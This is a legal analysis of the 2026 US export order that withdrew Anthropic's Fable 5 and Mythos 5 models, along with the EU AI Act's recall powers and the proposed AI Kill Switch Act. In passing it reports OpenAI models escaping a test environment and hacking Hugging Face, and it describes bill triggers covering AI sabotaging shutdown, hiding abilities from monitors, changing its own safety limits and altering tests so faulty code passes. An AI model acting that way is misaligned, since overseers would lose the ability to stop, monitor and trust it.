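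Fable 5 had been public for three days, and nobody has reported that the government identified it this way. On 18 June, four House members wrote to Lutnick to ask whether Commerce had followed the process and, if not, why it thought it could skip it. The Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026) cites the wrong paragraph for the comment period, but the period is required.

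Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who runs BIS, told a House hearing in July that Commerce had held no interagency review and had not needed one (S&P Global, 2026). He explained that the State, Defense and Energy departments review licence applications but do not have to approve is-informed letters. That is a good answer for such letters in general, but it doesn't meet the objection here, because section 4817 requires the departments to identify the technology before Commerce can control it.

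Commerce could reply that it had already consulted the public in November 2018, when BIS asked for comments on a list of possible emerging technologies that included artificial intelligence. But BIS was asking what it should control, and a court would have to read the statute very broadly to treat that request as identifying a model that Anthropic released in 2026.

#### Military intelligence

The second provision, section 744.22 of the EAR, requires no such process. BIS added it in January 2021 because ECRA calls for controls connected with foreign military intelligence services, according to its *Expansion of Certain End-Use and End-User Controls* (2021). BIS may require a licence for "specific exports, reexports, or transfers" of any item subject to the EAR, but only if it finds "an unacceptable risk" that the item will reach a military-intelligence use or user connected with a listed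 country. The listed countries include China, Russia, Belarus, Burma, Cambodia, Venezuela and embargoed countries such as Iran and North Korea.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Restrictions on exports, reexports, and transfers (in-country) to certain military-intelligence end uses* defines these uses narrowly, as work such as developing, operating or repairing weapons and other military items for a military intelligence organisation. Breaking into a hospital's computers would not clearly qualify. Harvard Law Review criticised the letter for not naming a military-intelligence use, but this objection is weaker than it looks because a risky user is enough to trigger the restrictions. If Commerce feared that Russia's GRU would use Fable 5, it did not have to connect the model to a weapon.

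The bigger problem is that Lutnick restricted everyone. His best reply is that spies don't identify themselves, and a GRU officer could open an account through a front company in Paris. But that argument would justify a worldwide ban on almost any useful American product, so the word "specific" would no longer limit the power. Mayer Brown accepted that the models' reported capabilities give the finding of risk some factual support in the public record, but it called a worldwide requirement on these grounds "without precedent".

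Anthropic could in theory have applied for licences, but BIS reviews applications under section 744.22 with a "presumption of denial". The applicant must also describe the military-intelligence use or user, and Anthropic would have had none to describe for, say, a Canadian who builds software for lawyers.

Section 4817 could support a control on every destination, but Lutnick appears to have skipped the process it requires. Section 744.22 requires no such process, but it concerns the military intelligence services of particular countries.

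Neither provision specifies how dangerous a model has to be before officials can act. Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, distinguishes two standards. Officials could ask whether the model adds to what an adversary can already do with other tools, or they could treat a sensitive ability as enough by itself. Anthropic's tests of weaker models matter a great deal under the first standard but hardly at all under the second. Hoefer thinks agencies will drift towards the second because it is easier to apply, though he takes seriously the argument that nobody can take back an ability once it has spread.

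Kessler told the House committee that the letter was "based on our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model". When asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, he said that CAISI, the testing centre elsewhere in the Commerce Department, did that work.

### Is using a model through an API an export?

Even a well-founded licence requirement applies only to exports, re-exports and transfers within a foreign country. An export normally means sending an item out of the United States, but releasing technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States also counts as a "deemed" export.

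Suppose one of Legion LegalTech's Canadian developers asks Fable 5 a question from Toronto, and a server in Virginia runs the model. The model's weights stay in Virginia, and only the text of the answer crosses the border. If the developer asks again from Legion's office in San Jose, nothing leaves the country, and Commerce would have to argue that the answer was a deemed export.

#### The weights

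The weights are the easiest part of a model to treat as an export. Rozenshtein calls them "the actual technology item itself", and sending a copy from San Francisco to Paris is much like sending a blueprint. A cloud company that moved the weights to a German data centre to give Europeans faster answers would probably be exporting them too. But a control on the weights alone would have left Fable 5 running for ordinary users, since they never received a copy.

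Lutnick named the models rather than their weights. Mayer Brown wrote that this would be the first time Commerce had treated an AI model itself as controlled technology. The EAR's definition of technology includes the word "models", but Mayer Brown traced that wording back to at least 1996, when BIS could not have been thinking of chatbots.

#### Access by foreign staff

Anthropic's foreign employees who work directly with the weights are the next clearest case. Showing controlled technology to a foreign colleague in San Francisco is a standard deemed export. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Deemed Exports* notes that the rule exempts permanent residents and people with certain protected status. A German researcher could therefore keep working on the model with a green card, but not on a temporary visa.

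The rules on object code, the machine instructions that a computer makes from source code, could also weaken the government's case. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Export* definition, giving a foreign person object code inside the United States is not a deemed export. A defendant could argue that weights resemble object code because they are billions of numbers that a computer uses and nobody reads like a document. The government would probably win, because BIS classified weights as technology in its 2025 rule and a developer can use them to build further models, but no court has decided the question.

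Foreign employees who only chat with Fable 5 are in the same legal position as customers. Rozenshtein warned that a control on foreign staff could shut out some of the researchers Anthropic needed to fix the alleged flaw.

#### The outputs

The government's best textual argument is that some of the model's answers could themselves be controlled technology. ECRA defines technology to include information necessary to develop, produce or use another item, and Rozenshtein suggested that some of a model's answers could meet this definition. Since 2022 the control list has covered certain technology for developing "intrusion software", programs that get past a computer's defences. If Fable 5 wrote a new working attack for someone in Moscow, Anthropic would arguably have sent controlled technology to Russia. The government would not need to stretch the meaning of "release" either, because the user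 would read the information.

But hardly any answers are like that. Recipes, poems and most legal drafting don't meet the definition of technology, so they are outside the EAR. The control on intrusion software also exempts information shared to report and fix security flaws. Lutnick did not identify any controlled items that the models' answers would help someone make or use, but he required a licence for the whole model.

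A ban on every answer makes sense only as a precaution, on the theory that nobody can reliably separate the dangerous answers from the rest. Rozenshtein pointed out that this makes the legal argument depend on whether Anthropic's safeguards worked, which the company and the government disputed. Another difficulty, raised in the Harvard essay, is that answers the model has not yet written are only potential technology, and BIS has said that potential access is not a release.

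#### The running service

To cut off ordinary users, Lutnick had to treat using the service as an export. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Release* rule, technology or source code is released only when a foreign person inspects an item in a way that reveals it, or receives it in speech or writing, but a Fable 5 user sees only the model's answers. When BIS wrote the current definitions in 2016, it explained that even "merely seeing an item briefly" is not necessarily a release.

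Commerce had also taken the opposite position on online software for years. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS concluded that remote use of cloud software was not an export, provided that the customer received no technology or source code. According to Mayer Brown, companies relied widely on these opinions, and BIS still had them on its website in June 2026. The opinions are not binding, since BIS's regulations warn against relying on an advisory opinion to decide whether an item is subject to the EAR. But they are strong evidence of what Commerce thought the law meant.

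The government's most serious reply is that access to a model makes distillation possible. A competitor can send the model a huge number of questions and train a new model on the answers, copying some of the first model's abilities without seeing its weights. Anthropic has itself accused DeepSeek and other Chinese developers of doing this. If distillation can copy much of what makes a model valuable, the government can argue that giving access amounts to handing over the technology.

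The Harvard essay answers that BIS doesn't treat giving object code to a foreigner in the United States as a deemed export, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes work backwards from it to something like the source code. The possibility of copying therefore isn't enough to make something a deemed export. The comparison is weaker for users abroad, because sending them object code is an export, but these users don't receive the model's code. Distillation is a good reason to restrict customers who send suspicious volumes of questions, but not to block someone who asks only a few, such as a lawyer in Toronto.

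In December 2024 BIS provided that a "software key", a code that lets someone use a program, needs the same licence as the program itself. API customers also have keys, so Commerce could also argue that giving one to a foreigner is like exporting Fable 5. But the rule fits a program that the customer already has or is about to get, whereas an API key only gives access to an account on someone else's computer. BIS also left the cloud opinions on its website, although the rule would have largely overturned them if it covered online services.

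#### The exception for published software

The EAR do not cover unclassified technology or software that is available to the public "without restrictions upon its further dissemination". Offering it through a subscription open to anyone is one way to make it public. The Harvard essay describes this as a plausible legal argument for Anthropic.

The argument that the exception applies looks weaker than the argument about release. Anthropic opened the Fable 5 service to the public but kept the model's weights secret and blocked users in China. Mythos 5 was never open to the public. The exception fits open models much better, because anyone can download their weights and pass them on. BIS could narrow the exception for AI, as it did for printable gun files. Until it does, developers that release their weights to everyone, including the GRU, may be outside the rules that Commerce applied to Anthropic,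 which kept its weights secret and filtered every exchange.

### Why the Remote Access Security Act matters

Five months before the letter, the House of Representatives passed a bill to give Commerce much of the power that Lutnick later assumed he had. The Remote Access Security Act would add "remote access" to the activities that Commerce can control under ECRA, alongside exports, re-exports and transfers. The term covers a foreign person's use of an item in another location through the internet or a cloud service. The Commerce secretary would first have to decide that the use could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy.

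The bill's sponsor, Mike Lawler, told the House that under existing laws and regulations, physical export controls "do not apply to remote access of items". The debate in the Congressional Record's *Remote Access Security Act* (2026) was mostly about Chinese companies renting advanced American chips in foreign data centres. Bill Huizenga said that if "you can't buy it", you shouldn't be able to rent it. Another supporter, Michael Baumgartner, also mentioned access to tools for offensive hacking, which is close to what officials feared from Mythos.

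The House passed the bill by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January, according to The Lobby's *Remote Access Security Act*. Policy Soup's *Remote Access Security Act* shows that the bill was still in the Senate Banking Committee in August.

The bill is good but not conclusive evidence against Lutnick's reading. It would amend ECRA in dozens of places to add remote access, which would be mostly pointless if "export" already included it. But judges are wary of using a bill that has not become law to interpret an older law, because members may vote for it merely to remove a doubt. Gabe Amo, the Democrat who managed the debate, was more cautious than Lawler, saying that current laws do not "explicitly" cover remote access.

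Passing the bill would remove the strongest objection to the June order, but Commerce would still have to show that the model was an item under its jurisdiction and that the department had a proper reason to require a licence for everyone.

### What the AI Diffusion Rule would have added

The Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule in its last days, in January 2025. Most of it concerned chips, but it also created a control list entry, 4E091, for the weights of the most advanced closed models, meaning those whose weights were not already public. BIS announced in May 2025 that it was rescinding the rule, which it said had "stifled American innovation".

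Sources differ slightly on what happened to the rule. Rozenshtein and the Harvard essay treat it as rescinded, while Mayer Brown and Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, describe a policy of not enforcing it. Either way, Commerce had no published standard in June 2026 for when a developer's model would need a licence.

The loss of the rule mattered less to Lutnick's power than it might seem, because an is-informed letter can cover an unlisted item. The rule also controlled weights, so full enforcement would not have stopped people from using Fable 5 online. The government did lose a clear rule on weights that it had announced in advance and that applied to every developer.

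Mayer Brown pointed out that BIS could create something similar quickly. The control list has a temporary category, 0Y521, for items that need control while officials work out a permanent classification. BIS could use it to publish the technical features that make a model dangerous. Other developers could then tell whether the control applied to their models, which they could not learn from a private letter to Anthropic.

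### Other powers the government already had

**Emergency economic powers.** The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) lets the president restrict dealings with foreign people and companies after declaring an emergency over a foreign threat. It covers transactions and services, so in that respect it suits an online model better than export law does. The Treasury has used it to stop Americans from supplying certain cloud services to Russia.

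But Congress exempted "informational materials", such as books, films and news, from these powers. Legion argued in its complaint that the exemption protected Fable 5. The Treasury, however, applies the exemption only to material that already exists. Fable 5 generates each answer on request, so a court might see the answers as a custom service.

Under section 4817(b)(4), the secretary may not use the emerging-technology provision that Lutnick cited to control technology described in IEEPA's list of exemptions. The Harvard essay overlooks this when it describes the exemption for informational material as a limit that the EAR lack. If Fable 5's answers count as informational material, Lutnick's emerging-technology ground has a serious problem. The limit does not apply to his other ground, military intelligence.

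The government has two different supply-chain powers. The Commerce Department can ban technology from foreign adversaries, as it did with Kaspersky, but Anthropic is American. The Pentagon can designate a supplier as a risk and keep it out of military contracts, but even a valid designation would leave the supplier free to serve everyone else.

The Defense Production Act, a Korean War law, lets the president make companies put government orders first and direct scarce resources to national defence. Congress has to renew most of it periodically. The Biden administration used the act's information-gathering power to make AI developers report on their most powerful models. The act is mainly a way to get products, so it is poorly suited to withdrawing one. The president can use its main powers to control the general distribution of a material in the civilian market only after finding that the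 material is scarce and essential to defence. Fable 5 was not scarce in that sense, because one customer's use of it did not prevent the military from using it.

None of these powers was clearly better than export law for withdrawing an American company's model from public use in an afternoon. Export law at least let Lutnick act on his own signature, and it did not require a declared emergency or foreign ownership of the company.

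### Who could challenge the order?

Weak legal arguments can be enough to sustain the order if nobody can challenge them in court. The Ninth Circuit ruled in the printable-gun dispute that ECRA largely shields Commerce from suits under the Administrative Procedure Act, so a company can't simply ask a judge to decide whether Lutnick gave adequate reasons.

It could argue instead that he had acted wholly outside his powers. In 2025 the Supreme Court said that such claims rarely succeed, comparing them to a "Hail Mary pass". The challenger usually has to show that the official broke a specific prohibition. Two of the objections to Lutnick's first ground come closest to meeting that test, because Congress limited section 4817 to technology identified in the required process and barred its use on informational materials. But the government could still rely on the military-intelligence ground,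 where the argument is about breadth.

A judge who did reach the meaning of "export" would not have to accept Lutnick's answer. The Supreme Court told judges in 2024 to interpret statutes for themselves, while giving some weight to an agency's consistent, long-standing view. Commerce's long-standing view on remote use of software was the opposite of Lutnick's.

Constitutional claims offer a better chance. In *Ralls v. CFIUS* (2014), a Chinese-owned company challenged an order to sell its American wind farms. Although Congress had barred courts from reviewing the president's decision, the federal appeals court in Washington held that due process entitled the company to see the unclassified evidence and respond to it. Anthropic could have made a similar claim because, by its account, the government gave it no specific details before barring it from offering its newest product to most of the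 world. The government would have replied that an emergency left no time to do so, but that argument grew weaker each week the order stayed in force.

A free-speech claim would be harder. Foreigners abroad generally can't claim First Amendment rights, so Anthropic or its American customers would have to bring the case and persuade a judge that the order restricted expression and not just a dangerous function.

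Anthropic's last option was to ignore the letter and raise these arguments in court if the government prosecuted. It could have cited the cloud opinions as proof that it had no fair warning. But the letter itself was a warning, and few executives would risk prison to have a court decide what "release" means.

#### Legion's lawsuit

Only Legion LegalTech, which had built its software for lawyers on Fable 5, is known to have sued over the order. It alleged that the order exceeded ECRA, IEEPA and the Administrative Procedure Act, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026). Anthropic was not a party to the suit. It told The Next Web that it was grateful to the administration for working to resolve the matter.

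Legion showed that a customer can have a real interest in such a case, but it was poorly placed to bring one. It had lost a service, while Anthropic had received the order and knew most about the technical facts. Legion's claim under the Administrative Procedure Act also faced ECRA's exemption from that Act.

Legion's suit ended before a court could rule on these issues. Lutnick lifted the controls a week after the company filed it, and the company dropped the case in July. Diana Shutzer, one of Legion's lawyers, said the dispute was about whether an agency can shut off commercial AI "without warning, without evidence, and without process", according to Spencer Fane.

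Legion could have tried to continue its case. Courts normally dismiss a case as moot when the disputed order is no longer in force, but they can let it proceed if the government may well repeat what it did. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit (2007) dismissed an arms maker's case against the State Department because it saw no reasonable expectation that the department would repeat its conduct. Legion had better evidence, since Lutnick had expressly reserved the right to restore the licence requirement. But continuing would have meant spending money on a case about a model Legion could use again.

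A government can avoid a ruling by lifting an order before a court decides on it, whether or not it intends to, and an order that lasts 18 days is especially hard to test in court. *Defense Distributed et al v. United States Department of State et al* (2023), from the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Texas, records the State Department's argument in the gun-file litigation that Defense Distributed's claims were moot because the department no longer regulated the files.

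### Judge Lin's ruling against the Pentagon

Anthropic's other dispute with the administration did produce a ruling on 27 August 2026, when Judge Rita Lin held that the Pentagon had illegally punished the company by labelling it a supply chain risk. She found that officials wanted to "make a public example out of Anthropic" for its "arrogance" in criticising the government, and that they had no "articulable basis" for believing the company would sabotage its own model (Huamani, 2026).

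At a hearing in July, government lawyers had argued that AI models are "so staggeringly enormous and opaque" that the Pentagon cannot check them the way it checks hardware. That is a reasonable point about the technology, and officials could make it about Fable 5 too. But Lin still wanted evidence that this supplier posed the risk the government claimed, even though the government had invoked national security.

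A claim that Lutnick had retaliated against Anthropic for its speech could draw on her reasoning. Because the claim would rest on the First Amendment, ECRA's exemption from ordinary review would not necessarily block it. Anthropic would also have had some evidence of retaliation. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the export order as proof that the Pentagon had been right to cut ties with the company. According to Rozenshtein, the government reportedly had no plans to control other models with comparable hacking abilities.

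The claim would still have been much harder to win than the Pentagon case. Commerce had a specific technical report about a specific product, even if the report exaggerated the danger. That same afternoon, Anthropic had declined a request to take the model down, which gives the order an explanation other than revenge. Commerce also restored Fable 5 once Anthropic had built a new safeguard and made promises about security. A government that wanted to punish the company might have kept the model offline.

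Lin's decision does not bind other judges, and the Associated Press expected the government to fight it. A separate case about a different supply-chain rule was still pending in the Washington appeals court in August. Lin's ruling makes it riskier for officials to use a security power against an AI company while publicly insulting it, but it does not settle whether using an API is an export.

### What the episode settled in law

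No court decided whether a model is controlled technology, whether using it through an API is an export, or whether fear of Russian and Chinese spying can justify restricting Canadians. The June order is a precedent only in the weak sense that officials issued such an order once and no judge blocked it.

Commerce did not retreat from its position either. When it partly restored Mythos 5 on 26 June, Lutnick still described access by foreign employees as deemed exports. On 30 June he withdrew the controls after an evaluation of "the diversion risks now presented", according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. His wording means he thought the danger had fallen, not that he had lacked the power to act. According to S&P Global, Kessler warned in July that BIS could restrict the models of developers that did not use the June executive order's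 voluntary process.

Mayer Brown warned that this reading could affect any company that sells AI through the cloud. If foreign use of Fable 5 is an export, foreign use of many other security tools may be one too, and so may a foreign engineer's work on them. Commerce has not tried to apply the idea that widely, and may have wanted only to deal with two models it considered dangerous. But a legal theory will be harder to defend in a later case if the government has applied it to one company and not to its competitors.

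A narrower order would be much easier to defend in court. BIS could require a licence for exporting a model's weights, or for serving named customers it has evidence linking to a listed military intelligence service. The customer-based requirement would still depend on treating access as an export, but it would fit the purpose of section 744.22. According to the Wall Street Journal's account of a call with Amodei, the June order was meant to take Fable 5 away from the public, and neither of these alternatives would have done that.

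## Laws that let, or would let, a government order a withdrawal

Howard Lutnick used an export law because Congress had never given any official a specific power to take an AI model off the market. The European Union has such a power and has been able to use it since 2 August 2026. Two members of Congress proposed an American version three weeks after Fable 5 came back.

### Seven elements of an enforceable order

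Earlier disputes show several ways in which an order can fail or end up in doubt. The list below is a working one, drawn from those disputes. An order is more likely to hold if the law behind it supplies all seven elements:

1. Power over the model itself. Italy's privacy authority could reach GPT-4 only through OpenAI's use of data, so new notices and forms were enough to bring it back.
2. A stated trigger, meaning what must happen, or what officials must fear, before they can act.
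3. A way to establish the facts. In June 2026 the two sides argued over a report that Amazon had written.
4. A clear command. Judges disagreed about whether the State Department had ordered Defense Distributed to remove its gun files or only asked.
5. Penalties. Google could ignore Senator Blackburn's demand that it shut down all its models because she had no way to punish it.
6. Reach over cloud hosts. Amazon, Google and Microsoft also offer Anthropic's models on their own platforms, so a law must either cover such companies or make the developer cut them off.
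7. Prompt review. Lutnick lifted his order after 18 days, before any judge had examined it.

These matter most when a company resists an order. If the company wants to stay on good terms with the government, an order can work without some of them.

### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act became law in August 2024. It has separate rules for general-purpose AI models, which can do many kinds of task and are built into other companies' products. The strictest rules apply to models that pose a "systemic risk", including frontier models. The European Commission, the EU's executive, enforces these rules itself through its AI Office. This avoids the kind of dispute over national jurisdiction that defeated Italy's fine against OpenAI.

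#### From evaluation to recall

*Article 92* of the EU's AI Act, as published by the European Commission, lets the AI Office evaluate a model if the provider's documents do not show whether the provider is following the law, or if the office wants to investigate a systemic risk. A warning from the act's panel of independent scientists is one likely reason for such an investigation. The office must first consult a board of member states, and the Commission can appoint outside experts to do the testing.

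The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets officials evaluating a model ask for its weights, the infrastructure that runs it, and everything the provider's own employees can access. They may also make the provider turn off its logging so that it cannot watch the tests. Such an evaluation would have given officials their own findings to defend, though it would not have settled every argument about Fable 5.

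The power to withdraw a model comes next, in the European Commission's *Article 93*. "Where necessary and appropriate", the Commission may request a provider to do any of three things:

- comply with its basic duties, such as keeping technical documentation;
- reduce a risk, if an evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern" of systemic risk in the EU;
- restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it.

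The word "request" in Article 93 is misleading, because the Commission can fine a provider that does not comply. Such a request is therefore closer to Lutnick's letter than to the phone calls that came before it.

It is less clear what officials must do before ordering a withdrawal. The text requires an evaluation before they can tell a provider to reduce a risk, which is a milder measure, but attaches no such condition to withdrawal. Read literally, it would let officials remove a model on less evidence than they need to demand a better safeguard. A provider would argue that a measure as drastic as withdrawal is not "appropriate" until officials have done at least as much work as the milder measure requires. A court would probably be sympathetic, since EU law generally requires officials to choose the least restrictive measure that works.

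In EU product law, withdrawing a product stops further supply, while recalling it takes it back from the people who have it or disables it. The act defines both terms for AI systems, not separately for models, but the distinction presumably carries over. To end access for existing users, as Anthropic did on 12 June, the Commission would be safest asking for a recall.

The AI Office may open a "structured dialogue" with the provider before it requests any of these measures. If the provider offers commitments that address a systemic risk, the Commission can make them binding and take no further action. Lutnick ended the Fable 5 dispute in much the same way, by accepting Anthropic's promises about future models, but he improvised the procedure.

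#### Urgent cases

Evaluations take time, so the July regulation also lets the Commission order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market. It may do so if there is an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or other public interests that the act protects. The Commission needs only a prima facie finding of an infringement, meaning that the evidence looks sufficient at first sight.

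The interim bans in the Commission's July regulation are the closest EU law comes to the June order, and they may also be the easiest part to challenge. The Commission wrote the regulation using two clauses of the AI Act that let it fill in the details of evaluations and of proceedings for fines. Neither clause mentions interim bans. When EU legislators wanted the Commission to have emergency powers over social networks, they put those powers in the Digital Services Act itself. A provider could therefore argue that the Commission has given itself a power the legislators did not grant, though no court has considered the point. The Commission could answer that Article 93 already lets it restrict a model and that the regulation only sets out a quick procedure for doing so.

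#### Fines and the courts

Under the European Commission's *Article 101*, a provider that deliberately or negligently fails to comply with an Article 93 measure risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, estimated that 3% would exceed €9 billion for Alphabet, Google's parent company. Article 101 sets the same 3% ceiling for refusing information or access, although Christoph gives it as 1%.

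Before the Commission can fine a provider, it must send the provider its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply of up to 50 pages. The provider can see the documents cited in the findings, with business secrets removed.

When the Commission asks for a withdrawal, providers also have the procedural rights in the EU's general law on product inspections, according to the act's introductory notes, which Springlex reproduces. Under that law, officials must state their exact grounds and, except in an emergency, give the company at least ten working days to respond. An EU provider could rely on those rights if it received a letter with as little detail as Lutnick's.

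According to Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 169*, the Court of Justice of the European Union can review every decision the Commission takes under the act. The court can also cancel, reduce or increase a fine. Suing does not automatically suspend a decision, so the company has to ask the judges to suspend it while the case continues. Final judgments in EU cases often take years.

#### Has the Commission used the power?

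The AI Office could enforce the rules on general-purpose models from 2 August, as scheduled, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). A package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus had postponed other parts of the act, but the official text, updated to 27 July, shows no change to Articles 92, 93 or 101.

The European Commission has told providers that talking to them about compliance remains its "first tool of choice", and that it may use its formal powers, including ordering a withdrawal, where talking is not enough. It soon used the mildest of those powers, the formal request for information. The AI Office sent the first requests on 24 August, according to the lawyer Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. More than 30 companies in the United States,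 Europe and Asia received them, according to Borak (2026) in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*. The Commission did not name the companies, according to Nemko's *EU orders leading AI labs to detail security practices*.

The requests followed hacking incidents involving models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. Euronews was still covering those incidents in mid-October (*EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents*, 2026). The Commission is not known to have asked anyone to withdraw a model.

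The European Commission may hesitate to order a withdrawal. Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, reported that the AI Office had 145 staff in July, of whom 38 worked on AI safety and 34 on regulation and compliance. Politics is probably a bigger obstacle than staffing. When the Commission announced an €890 million fine against Google under a different law, President Trump warned that the EU would pay "a very big price". Taking the best American model away from European businesses would provoke a much larger quarrel, and the businesses might object too.

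#### How the act would apply to Fable 5

The Commission had no enforcement powers in June 2026, but the act would suit a similar case today. It covers misuse as well as accidents, because providers of the most advanced models must address the risk that people will use those models for hacking. A provider might be in breach if users could easily get past a safeguard.

Anthropic would still have had a good defence. The Commission would have needed to show a systemic risk, and that would have been hard if Claude Haiku 4.5 could reproduce the most alarming result in Amazon's report. Export law did not require Lutnick to answer that argument in public.

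The act governs the EU market, so an order under it would not affect users in Chicago or Toronto. The Commission would address the order to the model's provider. Article 93 gives it no separate power over a cloud company that merely hosts someone else's model. A provider can presumably tell Amazon to stop serving a closed model in Europe, but it has no such control once the weights are public.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

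Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced their bill in the House on 23 July 2026. Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026) reported that OpenAI had disclosed on 21 July that two of its models had escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. The hack drew a lot of attention to the bill, but it cannot have shaped the text very much, because the copy on Lieu's website is dated 13 July, eight days before the disclosure.

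The sponsors also wrote in *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Ted Lieu, 2026) that Commerce had to "awkwardly use an export law" against Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5, and that their bill addressed the problems behind both incidents.

#### Who would have to obey

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill, would cover AI systems whose developers used computing power worth more than $100 million at market cloud prices. A company would have duties under the bill if it ran such a system, offered it to others online and, together with its affiliates, earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. Personal, academic and non-commercial uses would be exempt.

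Because the bill applies to companies that run a system, it could also cover cloud hosts. Amazon would have to obey an order about a Claude model if it had earned enough from offering it. A smaller host would fall below that threshold, as would a start-up that had spent $200 million on computing for a dangerous model but had few customers. The Department of Homeland Security would revise these definitions within 90 days and every year after that, so it could close such gaps.

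Covered companies would have to keep the technical ability to stop a model from running, cut off users' access to it, suspend particular accounts and shut the model down completely. They would also have to report serious incidents within 15 days of learning about them.

#### What would trigger an order

Homeland Security could issue an order only after deciding that a "covered incident" had occurred outside testing. There are four kinds:

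- someone or something sabotages a lawful instruction to shut the system down;
- the system does something its developer or operator did not intend and causes at least ten deaths or $100 million in economic damage;
- the system hides an ability, intention or action from whatever is monitoring it;
- there is a "loss-of-control scenario".

In a loss-of-control scenario, a system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend. The bill's examples include a system that changes its own safety restrictions without permission, disobeys instructions in a high-stakes setting or gains access to its own weights.

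This definition sets no minimum level of harm. AI agents sometimes cheat on tasks, for instance by altering a test so that faulty code appears to pass. Under a literal reading of the definition, this counts as an unintended goal, and Homeland Security could treat it as grounds for an order. The order would have to be "proportionate", so a sensible official would not shut down a model over an altered test, but the bill leaves much to that official's judgment.

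In another respect the trigger is narrow, because the emergency power applies only once an incident has occurred. Without an earlier incident, an official could not use it to prevent a disaster, even with good reason to expect one. The sponsors described the power more broadly, as covering systems that "can" cause catastrophic harm, and one of their supporters, Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation, spoke of a "credible risk". The bill does use the words "credible risk", but in instructions about the kind of shutdown system companies should build.

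#### The order and its review

The Homeland Security secretary would make the decision through the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), after consulting the Commerce secretary and the Director of National Intelligence. The order could require any of the measures that companies must be able to carry out, from suspending one account to a full shutdown. The company would have to preserve the model's weights and records, warn users where practicable and confirm that it had obeyed, which CISA would then check.

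The company could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours but would have to obey the order in the meantime. CISA would have five days to decide, and failure to respond would count as a refusal. The company could also go to the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days of the order, but the bill sets no deadline for the court to rule.

This would improve on export law, which largely shields Commerce from ordinary lawsuits. If the same timetable had applied to Lutnick's letter of 12 June, Anthropic would have had an answer by 19 June and could have gone to court well before the end of the month. But only the company that received the order could use this process. A customer like Legion LegalTech would get a warning but no clear right to challenge the order. The public might also learn little, because the bill exempts companies' non-public submissions from freedom-of-information requests.

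Disobeying an order could cost up to $20 million a day, and other violations up to $2 million a day. The penalties are civil, so executives would not risk prison as they do under export law. Homeland Security could also ask the attorney general to sue, and a company that ignored a judge's order would be in contempt of court.

#### Would it have covered Fable 5?

The bill probably would not have applied to Fable 5, despite what its sponsors wrote. It is about systems that escape their operators' control, whereas officials feared in June that people would misuse Fable 5. The model did what Amazon's researchers asked. Nobody died because of it, and nobody reported that it had hidden anything or resisted a shutdown.

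A government lawyer would have a weak argument under the bill's loss-of-control definition. The lawyer could argue that a model tricked into helping with that kind of work is pursuing an unintended goal, because Anthropic did not intend Fable 5 to help with it. But the bill's examples all involve a system acting against instructions, while here a person got around the restrictions. The bill also excludes incidents during structured testing, and Amazon's researchers were testing the model.

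The bill mentions misuse in one place, where it would require companies to be able to suspend users whom Homeland Security identified as likely to break the law. It would not require companies to suspend those users, and the secretary could issue an emergency order only after a covered incident. If the bill had been law in June, Lutnick would most likely have sent the same letter under the same export rules.

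The OpenAI case fits better. An opinion article in CyberScoop, *The AI Kill Switch Act is repeating the Clipper Chip’s mistakes*, objected that the bill's exemption for testing excludes the incidents that alarmed lawmakers. That seems too strong. The bill defines red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its flaws, as taking place in a controlled environment, and a model that has broken into another company's computers has left that environment. However, the bill also exempts "other structured testing" without defining it, so OpenAI could have argued that the exemption applied.

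#### The security objection

The CyberScoop article mainly objects that a mandatory kill switch is a backdoor, a deliberate weakness that attackers will eventually find. It compares the bill to the Clipper Chip, an encryption chip that the US National Security Agency developed in 1993 with guaranteed government access. Researchers found a serious flaw in that access system the next year. The article concedes that the comparison is imperfect, because the Clipper Chip threatened the secrecy of messages while a kill switch threatens the availability of a service. As banks and power grids come to depend on AI agents, an attacker who gained control of the switch could do enormous damage.

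The objection is weaker for a model like Fable 5, because Anthropic already had an off switch and the bill would not give the government one of its own. DW's *US floats AI 'kill switch' to stop rogue AI models* (2026) pointed out that officials would still depend on the company's cooperation. The objection would be much stronger if companies had to build remote shutdowns into software that runs on customers' machines, where no such control exists today.

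A sudden shutdown could cause harm even without an attacker. The bill addresses this only by directing Homeland Security to consider both the danger to critical infrastructure and gentler steps, such as slowing a system down or moving its users to an earlier version.

The sponsors' launch materials contain no real answer to the security objection. Supporters argued instead that customers would trust AI more if someone could stop it. "Brakes are the reason cars go fast," said Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network. That is a fair point about trust, but it will not reassure critics who think outsiders might gain control of the shutdown mechanism. Others reject the bill's premise. The Washington Examiner opinion article *An 'AI kill switch' won't stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026) called the scenarios behind the bill science fiction, a week after OpenAI disclosed that its own models had hacked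 another company.

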